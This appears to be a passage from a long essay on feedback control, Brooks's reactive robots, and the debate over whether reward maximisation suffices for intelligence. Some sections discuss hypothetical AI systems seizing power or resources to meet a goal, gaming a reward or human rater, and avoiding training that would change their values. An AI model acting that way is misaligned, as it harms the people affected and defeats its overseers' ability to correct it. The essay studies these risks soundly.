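A more serious difficulty is that people act to prevent errors that don't exist yet. Byrnes gives the example of not drinking water now to avoid needing a toilet later. The governor for a full bladder currently has no error, so it's unclear why it would affect the decision. In his own account, the brain has innate drives and a learned world model, predicts the consequences of a plan, and judges the plan by how good they seem. When a slightly hungry person chooses between going out for a meal and staying in to watch television, hunger is one consideration among several.

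The dispute depends largely on whether an error indicates which way to act. When the knot is too far left, the hand should move right, and when the body is too cold, it should produce heat. Byrnes contrasts this kind of regulation, where the best value lies between too much and too little, with winning at chess or making a billion dollars. A person who is a billion dollars short can't work out the next move from the size of the gap, and has to think of strategies and compare them.

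SlimeMoldTimeMold also applies the series' theory to AI, arguing that every known intelligence works by reducing errors towards zero. A person whose errors are all near zero is content to lie on a beach, but a machine that maximises reward never reaches such a resting point, because more reward is always possible. Nobody has seen a truly intelligent maximiser, so SlimeMoldTimeMold suggests that building one may be impossible, and that anyone who must build an artificial intelligence should build it from governors. SlimeMoldTimeMold concedes that a postal AI designed to minimise delivery times might stage a coup to stop people sending packages, but expects it to rest afterwards. One reader asked in the comments why the AI wouldn't seize as much matter as possible to make sure nobody could ever send a package again.

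Byrnes replies that maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative or its reciprocal. That only partly answers the argument, which was about errors that can reach zero, as a thermostat's can. His example of Joe is more persuasive. A mob boss credibly threatens to kill Joe's children in ten years, and Joe spends the decade accumulating money, knowledge and powerful friends. Joe is as much a feedback system as any other human, yet he seeks power because he foresees a terrible result. SlimeMoldTimeMold had pointed out that people and animals mostly relax when their needs are met. Joe's case suggests that whether they relax depends on what they foresee as well as on how they feel now.

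### Allen's three layers

Perceptual control theory describes existing organisms, so critics can question whether the control loops it proposes are really there. Brooks, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), avoided this problem by building his own systems.

Earlier mobile robots had followed a fixed cycle. Shakey, built at SRI in California in the late 1960s, sensed its surroundings, made a model of them, used the model to plan and then carried out the plan. Brooks notes in *Intelligence Without Reason* that such robots were extremely slow, even though they used the most powerful computers available and worked in mostly static rooms specially prepared for them. They spent much of their computing time on perception and building the model, and relatively little on planning and acting.

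Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, proposes replacing a robot's separate modules for seeing, modelling and planning with several "activity producers" that run in parallel, each with its own connection from sensing to action. He combines them using the subsumption architecture. The designer builds one layer that produces a complete behaviour, tests it on the robot, and then adds another layer on top without redesigning the one underneath.

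The earliest demonstration was a robot called Allen, described in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990). Its lowest layer kept it from hitting things. This layer treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. Allen added up the forces and moved in the resulting direction if the total was large enough. A separate reflex stopped it whenever something was directly in front of it. With only this layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody came near, and then scurried away.

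The wander layer generated a random heading every ten seconds or so. It added this heading to the forces from obstacles, and the result replaced the direction that the avoidance layer would have sent to the motors. The layer above it used the sonar to look for a distant place and replaced the random heading with one towards that place.

Suppose Allen's top layer sets a heading due north with a strength of 1, and a person stands two metres away to the north-east. If an obstacle at one metre pushes with a strength of 1, this person pushes with a strength of a quarter, and Allen turns about 12 degrees west of north. If the person steps up to one metre away, the push is four times as strong and Allen turns about 67 degrees west of north. The top layer has no record of the person, but it monitors the turning of the wheels, so it can detect that Allen has drifted off its route and send down a corrected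 heading.

Brooks's robots use a fairly simple mechanism to override one signal with another. Each layer is a network of small state machines, which have a few registers and timers and send one another short numbers along fixed wires. A higher layer can inhibit a wire, which blocks its messages, or suppress it, which blocks them and substitutes the higher layer's own. In the version Brooks described in 1990, the effect lasts for two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds on most of the robots. A higher layer must therefore keep sending messages to stay in control, and if it stops, the lower layer takes over almost at once.

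These layers need very little computing power. Brooks and his colleagues put a three-layer program for two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, on a single chip with 256 logic gates. The cars avoided obstacles, wandered, and chased moving objects. They also kept a small distance from whatever they were chasing, because the chasing layer moved them forward and the collision layer stopped them. The program had no rule for keeping that distance.

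Allen's top layer is reactive only in some senses. It selects a place to go and keeps correcting its course towards it. Brooks calls the layer non-reactive, but emphasises that it uses the same kind of machinery as the reflexes below it. Allen had a stored target and some memory, but no model for predicting what its actions would do.

### Walking and collecting cans

Genghis was a six-legged robot about 35 centimetres long, with roughly one kilobyte of working memory. In *A Robot that Walks*, Brooks (1989) describes building its controller in steps, ending with 57 state machines. Two machines per leg were enough to make it stand, by holding each motor at a stored position, and with 32 machines in total it could walk.

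No part of the controller contains a description of walking as a whole. One machine signals the legs to lift in some order, for example three legs every 1.2 seconds. Lifting a leg triggers a reflex that swings it forward. Another machine keeps the sum of the six leg angles at zero, so when one leg swings forward, the legs on the ground move back a little and push the body along. Another reflex then lowers the raised leg.

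With these reflexes alone, the robot pitched heavily on rough ground. Brooks added machines that eased off a leg when the force on it was too high, and then others that corrected a fault in this method when the body tilted steeply. On a course with one obstacle five centimetres high, the standard deviation of the pitch readings from a tilt sensor fell from 3.6 to 2.3 with the first addition and to 1.9 with the second. The test was modest, but it shows that new layers could improve the robot's performance without changes to the old ones.

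The last additions let Genghis wait until its infrared sensors detected something moving, such as a person, and then follow it. A single machine steered the robot by changing the position at which the legs on one side stopped swinging back. This shortened their strokes, so the robot turned. Powers's higher loops likewise change the set points of the loops below.

Herbert had a more complicated job, which was to wander around offices, find a drinks can, pick it up and return it to where the robot had started. Its designer, Jonathan Connell, allowed it no memory lasting longer than three seconds and no messages between its behaviours. According to Brooks, the part that found cans drove the robot up to a can but sent no signal to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when they stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its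 fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would draw back its arm as if it had found the can itself.

To return to its starting point, Herbert had to know whether it was on the way out or the way back. It used the position of its fingers for this, in place of a memory. If they were apart, as they would be with a can between them, it followed one set of rules, such as turning left after going through a door southbound. If the hand was empty, it followed another set. An observer would probably have thought that Herbert was planning paths and building a map.

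There is better evidence that Herbert could do each part of its task than that it could do the whole task. Brooks reports that Herbert found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than a hundred times and navigated reliably for many hours. It did the complete task in one final demonstration. He blames the hardware, because the chips came loose in their sockets at least every 15 minutes on average. He may well be right, but that one successful run is still the main evidence that all the behaviours worked together.

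### The world as its own model

Brooks concludes from these robots that "the world is its own best model." A stored model takes time to build and may be out of date before the robot uses it. Whenever the robot needs information, it can instead look again at the world, which is always up to date and contains every detail.

Brooks also argues that no single description of a scene suits every purpose. In a classic AI puzzle, a monkey has to work out how to reach some bananas by standing on a box, and the program receives a description in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. A robot that senses only what its present task requires doesn't need a general description. Brooks also points out that evolution took far longer to produce sensing and movement than reasoning, and infers that reasoning is the easier part.

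The argument is convincing about the present state of things a robot can sense. Looking at a staircase is better than remembering it. But a planner uses its model mainly to predict what an action would do, and the robot can't observe that without performing the action. This matters little when a robot can easily recover from mistakes, as Allen could by bumping into something and trying again, but it matters more when an action can't be undone.

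### Kirsh's objection

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to *Intelligence Without Representation* in the same volume of the journal. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) attributes to Brooks the claim that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. For Kirsh, an agent with the concept of red can recognise that an apple and a tin of paint share a property, and can consider whether some other object might have it too. This requires more than an internal signal that varies with something outside, and Brooks's robots already had many such signals.

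Kirsh accepts that a creature can do a great deal without concepts. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. A player can see from the shape of a gap whether a piece fits, and a correct piece never makes a later piece impossible to place, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. A player who can't choose between five similar pieces can try one and look at where it fails to fit. Kirsh calls such activity "situation-determined". A creature can act this way successfully only if it can perceive enough clues from where it is, and if acting on them doesn't lead it into traps or dead ends.

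He then lists five kinds of activity that he thinks fail this condition:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one often has to predict
- responding to things beyond the range of the senses, such as future dangers
- understanding a situation from an objective point of view, as when following a new recipe or taking advice
- solving problems, such as how to rearrange a refrigerator to fit in a new pot
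- creative activity that no present stimulus determines, including much of language

Making tea for guests involves several of these. Reflexes like Herbert's could handle the pouring and stirring. But somebody has to work out how many cups, saucers and biscuits the guests will need, and arrange them on a tray so that nothing falls over on the way to the parlour. Where the first cup should go depends on what else has to fit on the tray, so seeing the cup isn't enough to decide where to put it.

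Advice poses a different problem, because it can change how a listener will respond to something they haven't yet seen. Kirsh imagines someone hearing that a friend has broken his legs in a car accident. The listener now expects to see the friend on crutches, and can recognise him from a distance. It is hard to see how a robot like Herbert, whose fixed rules respond to a few specific signals, could take in such advice.

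Kirsh also considers what a household robot would need. A controller that finds a can by its red streak and shiny circular top won't find a coffee cup, though picking up the two objects is much the same task. The designer can add a layer for cups, but then the designer, not the robot, has noticed the similarity. When the robot makes a midnight snack, it could choose what to take from the refrigerator according to whichever need is greatest. That method fails once taste, diet, appearance and comfort all matter, or when it would be better to skip breakfast in return for an excellent lunch.

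These examples are not equally strong. Tom and Jerry chased moving objects without predicting anything, so dealing with other agents doesn't always require a theory of what they will do. Several of the arguments also rest on Kirsh not seeing how else a creature could manage, which is weaker than showing that it couldn't. The tea tray and the advice are harder to dismiss, because in both cases the senses can't supply the information needed to act well at the time of acting, so it must come from memory or prediction.

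### Brooks's replies and the missing step

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, also from 1991, Brooks responds to his critics and denies having said that robots should contain no representations. He rejects a central model built from symbols that a reasoning program can manipulate, but allows partial models that serve a particular task.

His main example is Toto, a robot by Maja Mataric that built a map of an office as it wandered along the walls. When Toto detected a new landmark, such as a corridor, an unused piece of its network came to represent that landmark and linked to the pieces for neighbouring landmarks. To send the robot somewhere, a higher layer activated the piece for the destination. The activation spread from piece to piece, adding up the distance, until it reached the piece for Toto's current landmark, where it indicated the direction of the shortest route. The network also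 predicted which landmark Toto should detect next.

Toto could head for a place beyond the range of its sensors, which answers part of Kirsh's objection. Brooks concludes that systems of this kind can have goals, make plans and form expectations without central control or symbols. But Toto remembers, predicts where it will arrive and stores a destination, so it isn't reactive in any of the three senses of the word. It shows that simple distributed parts can plan, which is a different claim from saying that a robot can do without planning.

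Some critics suggested that Brooks privately knew he would need to add conventional reasoning. Brooks denies this, and writes that his approach can be extended to all of human intelligence. He expects thought and consciousness to emerge as robots deal with more complex worlds, without anyone programming them in. He calls this an empirical question, and admits that nobody could yet say whether his approach would scale up to arbitrarily complex systems, though he thinks the same was true of traditional AI.

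As signs of progress, he reports that his robots worked in offices where people walked about freely, that the number of sensors had grown from 20 on one walking robot to more than 150 on its successor, and that new control mechanisms had made it easier to add layers. These results show that the method could handle bigger versions of the same problem. An open-ended task is a different problem, because a person may ask for something the designer never considered, and the robot must then find a suitable behaviour for itself.

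Brooks lists this among the unsolved problems. He calls it "synthesis", meaning the automatic derivation of a behaviour that will carry out a given task, and he doesn't expect progress on it soon. The robots had learned to calibrate their sensors, build maps and coordinate behaviours they already had. One six-legged robot learned to walk in a minute or two, using a switch on its belly that detected when it had sagged to the floor. But none had learned an entirely new behaviour, and an attempt to produce one by simulated evolution had failed. The robots had the competence of simple insects in a few respects, but their designers still supplied each new behaviour.

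Brooks responded to Kirsh's title in Brooks (1997), *From earwigs to humans*. By then he had moved directly from insect-like machines to Cog, a humanoid upper body that his group began building in 1993. The project was based partly on the idea that a humanoid acting on immediate sensory data would behave more like a person than one with an elaborate world model. Cog could reach for objects, turn towards sounds and imitate some movements, but it never came close to doing the range of things Kirsh had listed.

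### Planners above reflexes

The programme had more success in products. In 1990 Brooks, Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had helped build Genghis, founded the company that became iRobot. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner, released in 2002, covered a floor without a map by spiralling, following walls and bouncing off furniture. This works because dirt stays where it is and crossing the same patch twice does no harm. Even so, in 2015 the company released a model that used a camera to build a map. It could clean in straight rows, return to its dock when the battery ran low, and then resume where it had stopped.

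Most robotics researchers who wanted both quick reactions and long plans combined feedback loops with a planner. In the common three-layer design, which Erann Gat described in a 1998 survey, fast feedback loops at the bottom keep almost no memory. A sequencer above them records what has happened and switches the loops on and off. A slower planner at the top works with predictions. In a delivery robot, for instance, the planner would choose a route, and the sequencer would turn it into steps such as following a corridor to the third door. The bottom layer would steer around people on the way. If the door was shut, the sequencer would detect the failure and request another route from the planner.

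Brooks dismissed designs of this kind when they began to appear. He thought the reactive part improved performance slightly and only postponed the point at which the reasoning part would fail. This was a reasonable worry about the planners of 1991, because a planner that needs a complete symbolic description of a room still needs one even with a good reactive layer beneath it.

Several leading robots of 2025 and 2026 still divide control into fast and slow layers, but trained neural networks have replaced most of the hand-written rules. Helix, which Figure announced in February 2025 for its humanoid robots, pairs a large vision and language model that runs seven to nine times a second with a smaller network that controls the upper body 200 times a second. In January 2026 Figure added a network for balance and whole-body movement that runs a thousand times a second. Google DeepMind's Gemini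 Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, has one model that breaks a request into steps and another that turns each step into movements.

These designs keep Brooks's point that a robot can't wait for a slow process to finish before it reacts, but they put something different above the reflexes. In a subsumption design, each layer connects sensors to motors and does one job that its designer chose. The upper model in these robots takes in a spoken or written request, relates it to what the cameras show and passes instructions down, so it can receive the kind of advice Kirsh discussed.

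## The view that reinforcement by reward is enough

Brooks's robots depended on their designers for every new behaviour. A system that learns from reward can find new behaviours itself by trying actions and repeating those that were rewarded. Some researchers think that enough of this learning could produce general intelligence. In this debate, a "reactive" agent is one that has no world model and doesn't look ahead when it acts. Both sides allow an agent to remember what has happened to it, so memory isn't in dispute.

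### From the puzzle box to the corridor

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in slatted boxes with food outside. In one box, a cat could open the door by pulling a loop of string. At first it scratched, bit and pushed at everything until it caught the loop by accident. Over many trials the useless actions disappeared. One cat took 160 seconds to escape the first time and about 7 seconds after two dozen trials. The improvement was gradual and uneven, which Thorndike took as evidence that the cat had not figured out how the latch worked.

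He summed this up in the law of effect. When satisfaction follows a response, the connection between the situation and the response grows stronger, and the animal becomes more likely to respond that way when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. On this account, the food strengthens the link between seeing the loop and pulling it, but the cat need not store the fact that pulling leads to food.

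B. F. Skinner built a research programme on the same principle from the 1930s. He showed that a trainer can produce complicated behaviour by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it, which he called shaping. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957) he extended the account to language. Noam Chomsky attacked the book in a famous review. One of his examples, as Herbert Roitblat recounts in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, was a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would have to assume that the person had previously been rewarded for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting. But the person might just as well have said "crooked" or suggested lunch, and Skinner couldn't identify the feature or the earlier reward in any of these cases.

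Reinforcement learning in machines grew partly out of this work. Richard Sutton says in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), that he came to the field through the study of animal learning. A reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it, and the law of effect leaves open which of those actions the agent should repeat. Sutton's method of temporal-difference learning, published in 1988, deals with this problem.

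The method keeps an estimate V of the value of each state, meaning the reward the agent can expect from there onwards. After every step it adjusts the estimate for the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent left, s′ is the state it entered, and r is the reward for the step. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The expression in brackets is the error, the difference between what the agent expected before the step and the reward it got plus what it expects now.

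Suppose an agent walks down a corridor of three squares, A, B and C. Stepping out of C brings a reward of 1 and ends the run, and the other steps bring nothing. All values start at 0, and to keep the arithmetic simple α is 0.5 and γ is 1. After each run the estimates are:

| Run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
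| 5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On the first run only C changes, because only the step out of C brings a reward. On the second run the agent steps from B into C, which now has a value of 0.5, so B rises to 0.25. On the third run A rises in the same way. Value spreads back one square per run, though the agent has no map and never looks more than one step back. With more runs all three values approach 1. If γ were 0.9, they would approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so squares nearer the reward would be worth more.

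In a building with many corridors, the agent could store a value for each action in each place, adjust these values in much the same way, and always choose the action with the highest value. It would then reach the reward by looking up stored values.

The price of having no model appears when the reward goes away. Suppose somebody removes it after the fifth run. On the sixth run C falls to 0.48, but A rises from 0.5 to 0.66, because B still had a high value when the agent entered it. A rises again on the seventh run, to 0.77, and starts to fall only on the eighth. A planner with a map of the corridor would lower its estimate for A as soon as it found the end empty. (Psychologists use changes of this kind to tell habits from goal-directed actions in animals.)

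Sutton contrasts a thermostat, which drives an error to zero and is "told what to do", with a reward maximiser, which has to work that out. The error in the corridor shows whether things went better or worse than expected, but not which other action would have been better, so the agent has to try the others. This makes learning from reward slow, but it lets an agent pursue the kind of goal that was a problem for the feedback theory, such as winning at chess.

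In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon used this method to learn backgammon by playing against itself, and reached the level of strong human players. Like Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe player, it combined learned values with a short look-ahead.

### What "Reward is enough" claims

The modern form of the view comes from *Reward is enough* (2021), by the DeepMind researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. They hypothesise that an agent's intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" (being a means to it) in whatever environment the agent inhabits.

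The first example is a squirrel whose reward is to have as little hunger as possible. To do well, it needs perception to find good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to choose where to store them and memory to find them again. It also needs some social intelligence to bluff about where the nuts are, so that other squirrels don't steal them. The second example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. It must tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them and remember where they go. It would do better if it could also predict mess from what people say and persuade young children to make less.

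AI researchers had usually given each ability its own objective, such as labelling objects correctly for perception. Silver and colleagues think a single reward explains both why an agent needs an ability and how its abilities come to work together. They expect the choice of reward to matter little. For example, an agent that got one point for every round pebble it collected would have to recognise pebbles and find beaches. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, quarry and shape new pebbles, persuade people to help, or build a pebble-collecting corporation.

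Three claims, about goals, abilities and learning, are easy to confuse here. Sutton's older "reward hypothesis" holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. The reward-is-enough hypothesis holds that doing well at one simple goal in a rich enough world would require all the abilities associated with intelligence. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in such a world would in practice become generally intelligent. They offer no guarantee of how much experience this would take, and accept that one can construct environments where learning fails.

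None of the three implies that stamped-in responses like those Thorndike described would be enough. The main hypothesis is "agnostic to the nature of the agent", which may use its whole history of observations and actions to choose what to do. The squirrel's list of abilities includes planning, and the paper counts model-based learning among the ways to maximise reward. In the AIhub interview, Sutton says that he is "totally on board with models" and that the paper left them out because it was about the problem. He says reward is enough for the problem but "not for the solution". He thinks the reward drives the agent to create a model because the agent needs one to get the reward.

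The paper also contains an argument against fixed responses. An early human might have been born in the Arctic and needed to know about polar bears and ice, or in Africa and needed to know about lions and savannah. No agent has room to store in advance everything it might need to know in every possible life, so it has to learn. This rules out a finished list of responses in a rich world, but not a model-free agent that never stops learning, which would also adapt, though slowly, as the one in the corridor did.

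The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels without nuts or soil, and found that they made the movements of burying their first nuts on a bare floor. A squirrel that stores food in autumn may therefore be following an inherited routine, which spread because it left ancestors with food in winter, rather than planning for winter itself. Behaviour that gets the reward can come from a planner or from a reflex shaped by past success, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one an agent will be.

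The paper's best evidence comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of a game. It developed skill in openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier programmers had treated as separate problems, and found strategies that changed how people play. But AlphaZero has the rules of the game, which are a perfect world model, and it searches through possible continuations before it moves. Its success therefore shows what a simple reward can produce in an agent that plans, not in a reactive one.

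### Whether the hypothesis says anything

Roitblat complains that the thesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that the argument for it is circular. The paper defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then uses reward maximisation to explain intelligence. He compares this to the doctor in Molière who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

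Sutton comes close to granting this in the AIhub interview, where he says that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". The paper makes a more substantial claim. Silver and colleagues point out that a designer can get any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, such as producing correct sentences. Their hypothesis is that abilities such as language would arise from rewards for other things, such as food. This could be false, but that would be hard to show in practice, because if language failed to appear, a defender could say that the environment wasn't rich enough or that the agent wasn't good enough at maximising reward. Slides for a McGill University course on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, present it as a thought experiment, which seems fair for the main hypothesis. The conjecture about learning agents is easier to test,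 since researchers can build the agents.

Roitblat's other objection is more damaging to the view that reinforcement is enough. A reward can only select among things the agent already does. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would be. This limitation was hard to see in Skinner's experiments because rats tend to touch levers anyway, and pigeons will peck a lit key in a dark box even without a reward. Roitblat argues that AlphaZero had a similar head start. Its designers gave it a representation of the board, the legal moves, turn-taking and a search method, so it never had to learn that it was playing a game.

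This is right about AlphaZero, but selection can produce new things if the pieces are small. A program that outputs one letter at a time can write any sentence, but it lacks a way to find the ones worth rewarding. In a maze with 20 forks, where one wrong turn ends the attempt and only the exit brings a reward, an agent that turns at random gets out about once in a million attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Shaping helps by rewarding progress along the way, but someone has to know what counts as progress.

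Silver and colleagues answer that the agent can also learn from other signals. It can learn values that act as intermediate rewards, as in the corridor, build a model that predicts what it will observe, or watch other agents. The learned values help only after the agent has reached the reward at least once, so in the maze it would need one of the other two. Silver and colleagues thus defend the view that reward is a sufficient objective by giving the agent more than reward to learn from. Experiments in which rats learned a maze without any food in it suggest that animals also learn from more than reward.

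### The charge of behaviourism

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that the reward-is-enough hypothesis is a narrower version of Skinner's radical behaviourism, with states and actions in place of stimuli and responses, and reward in place of reinforcement. Skinner thought that shaping could account for arbitrarily complex behaviour, including language and culture, and Silver and colleagues make similar claims for reward. They distinguish reinforcement learning from behaviourism on the grounds that it lets the agent construct and use an internal state. Glukhov responds that Skinner never denied that inner states exist, but treated them as by-products of the organism's genes and history, where he looked for the causes of behaviour.

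Behaviourism and reinforcement learning address a similar problem, since both treat an agent's environment and its history of reward as the source of its abilities. But Glukhov quotes a diagnosis that behaviourism declined because it tried to explain behaviour without reference to inner mental activity. Reinforcement learning researchers can't ignore what happens inside the agent, because somebody has to write the program that learns. Sutton makes this point in the AIhub interview, saying that the field studies the algorithms inside the mind and doesn't try to reduce the mind to stimuli and responses. The criticism would apply to someone who claimed that model-free reinforcement is all an intelligent agent needs.

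Glukhov has a better argument about the kitchen robot. Silver and colleagues write that maximising cleanliness "must" yield perception, language and other abilities. Glukhov points out that it could also yield a robot that keeps the kitchen clean by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. The designer would have to add rules against this and update them whenever the family bought a new pet. So some of the intelligence in a well-behaved robot comes from the person who writes the rules.

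A robot that overcame a household of people determined to stop it would need considerable planning and social intelligence, so this outcome doesn't refute the hypothesis. Simpler shortcuts are a problem for it, because a robot that can keep the kitchen clean by locking the door needs hardly any of the abilities on the list. A simple reward produces complex abilities only where no simple behaviour earns most of that reward. Silver and colleagues rely on the richness of the natural world to rule out such shortcuts, but bacteria and plants live in the same world and reproduce very well without language or planning.

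### One number for everything

The reward in *Reward is enough* is a single number. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising such a number could produce learning, imitation and basic forms of language, but argue that it can't account for the rest of intelligence. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and social contact, some of which need attention at once while others can wait for days. Animals have many objectives even though evolution may have selected them by a single criterion, reproductive success.

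Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that maximizing a weighted sum rules out some good compromises. Suppose a squirrel can feed in three places. An open field scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, a hollow tree scores 0 for food and 10 for safety, and a hedge scores 4 for each. If food has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the field scores 10w and the tree 10(1 − w). At least one of them always scores 5 or more, while the hedge always scores 4. No choice of weights makes the hedge best, even though a squirrel that needs some food and some safety on every outing should feed there.

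A different formula avoids this. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the field and the tree get 0 and the hedge gets 4. But this creates another problem when rewards add up over time. A squirrel that visits the field one day and the tree the next collects 10 of each, while two visits to the hedge bring only 8 of each. Alternating is better if the total over both days is what matters, yet the new reward gives it 0 and the hedge 8. To fix this, the reward would have to depend on what the squirrel had already collected. For some preferences, no formula works. If safety always comes first and food only breaks ties, and both can vary continuously, then the ordering can't be represented by giving each option a single number.

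Whether this matters depends on what one means by goals, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes of the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that preferences must meet for a reward to represent them, without declaring the hypothesis true or false. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a single reward excludes goals that an agent can't compare or measure on a common scale. A person torn between a career and a friendship may have such goals, but it's less clear that an agent needs them to be intelligent.

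Another argument by Vamplew and colleagues bears more directly on the difference between reactive and goal-directed systems. An agent that receives only the combined reward can't adjust when the importance of one part changes. Suppose one route brings 5 units of food and 2 of danger, and another brings 4 of food and 1.5 of danger. If food and danger count equally, the routes score 3 and 2.5, and the agent takes the first. If an injury then makes danger matter three times as much, the scores become −1 and −0.5, and the agent should switch. An agent that stored only the totals has to relearn them, but one that recorded food and danger separately can recalculate at once. It changes its behaviour because the value of an outcome has changed, which is part of what defines a goal-directed agent. But it does this without predicting anything step by step, so it still couldn't work out what to do if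 one of the routes closed.

### What reward does to the agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) objects to the assumption that an agent trained on reward will try to get reward. He argues that reward is a signal that changes the agent, and that the agent's goals, if it has any, depend on which of its tendencies the signal strengthened. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward to doing the task when it can't do both.

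He imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". Later the robot learns how the button works. He sees no reason why it would then seize the button, because its training has strengthened tendencies to do with rubbish and no thoughts about the button. Pressing the button itself would make the robot more inclined to press it and less inclined to tidy up, and its present tendencies give it no reason to want that change.

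Turner disputes the argument that training should produce agents that aim at reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Training, Turner answers, selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If the rewarded target is the only red object in the training environment, training also selects for agents that seek red objects. Evolution selected for genes that spread, yet it produced animals that want food and company. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that it explores thoroughly. For a person, that would mean trying every drug. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, partly because some experiments would destroy them.

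Turner limits his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. The replies in the comments mostly concern what happens as the agent becomes more capable. Paul Christiano argues that an agent which understands the world well and picks the actions it expects to bring reward will usually earn more than one which just tries to complete the task, so training would favour it over time. Steven Byrnes thinks the outcome depends on whether the agent comes to care about the task before it understands its own training. If it does, it may deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Byrnes would say that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward, whereas Turner says it won't. Lukas Finnveden adds that when the reward is a human rating, seeking reward and trying to complete the task constantly lead to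 different actions, because an agent can nearly always gain a little by considering what the rater will like.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, reports a further objection from the writer Gwern Branwen, that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. AlphaZero is a clear example because it compares moves by their predicted chance of winning, which is its reward, and so optimises reward while it plays. Language models complicate the matter in another way, because they are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts, which can then strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he believed in 2022.

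The difference between running a policy and producing one also matters here. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target state an agent steers towards from the success metric that shaped the agent. It notes that in people and other continual learners, both operate at the same time. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about the success metric, so they can accept nearly everything Turner says, because an agent's abilities may serve to maximise reward even if the agent never thinks about reward.

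But Turner's account makes it less safe to infer that a machine trained by reward is goal-directed. Reward may strengthen a wish for clean rooms and a plan for getting them, or it may strengthen a large set of rules such as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". A machine that followed such rules would resemble the blue-minimising robot. Researchers have to look inside trained agents to find out which kind they have produced, and some have found signs of planning.

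### Experience and world models

Silver and Sutton restated the programme in 2025 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. By then large language models, trained mostly to imitate human text, had become far more general than any game-playing agent. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this breadth but argue that imitation can't take a system much beyond what people already know. They propose that agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years.

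Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. The checker supplies an exact reward automatically, but most activities have no such checker. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents trained in simulators never progressed from closed problems to open-ended ones with many ill-defined rewards.

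They propose "grounded" rewards, which come from measurements of the world rather than from an expert's opinion of an untried action. A health assistant, for instance, could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A person's rating of a cake is also a grounded reward if it comes from tasting the cake and not just reading the recipe.

Silver and Sutton say in this essay that the argument of *Reward is enough* "may" be correct about a single reward, but they acknowledge that one fixed reward doesn't seem to suit an AI that people want to direct towards many different goals. They suggest a neural network that turns a user's request into a reward by choosing and combining measurements. "Improve my fitness" might produce a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and "help me learn Spanish" one based on exam results. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then correct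 the network over time. This partly answers Glukhov and Vamplew's objections, since human judgement again helps shape the reward and the reward draws on many quantities, though the agent still receives a single number.

The essay also discusses what *Reward is enough* left open. Silver and Sutton suggest building a world model that predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, including the reward. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, the health assistant would predict how each would affect the user's sleep and heart rate, compare the two and choose. It would correct the model as it gained experience. An agent with a memory, a world model and an explicit goal is not reactive in any sense.

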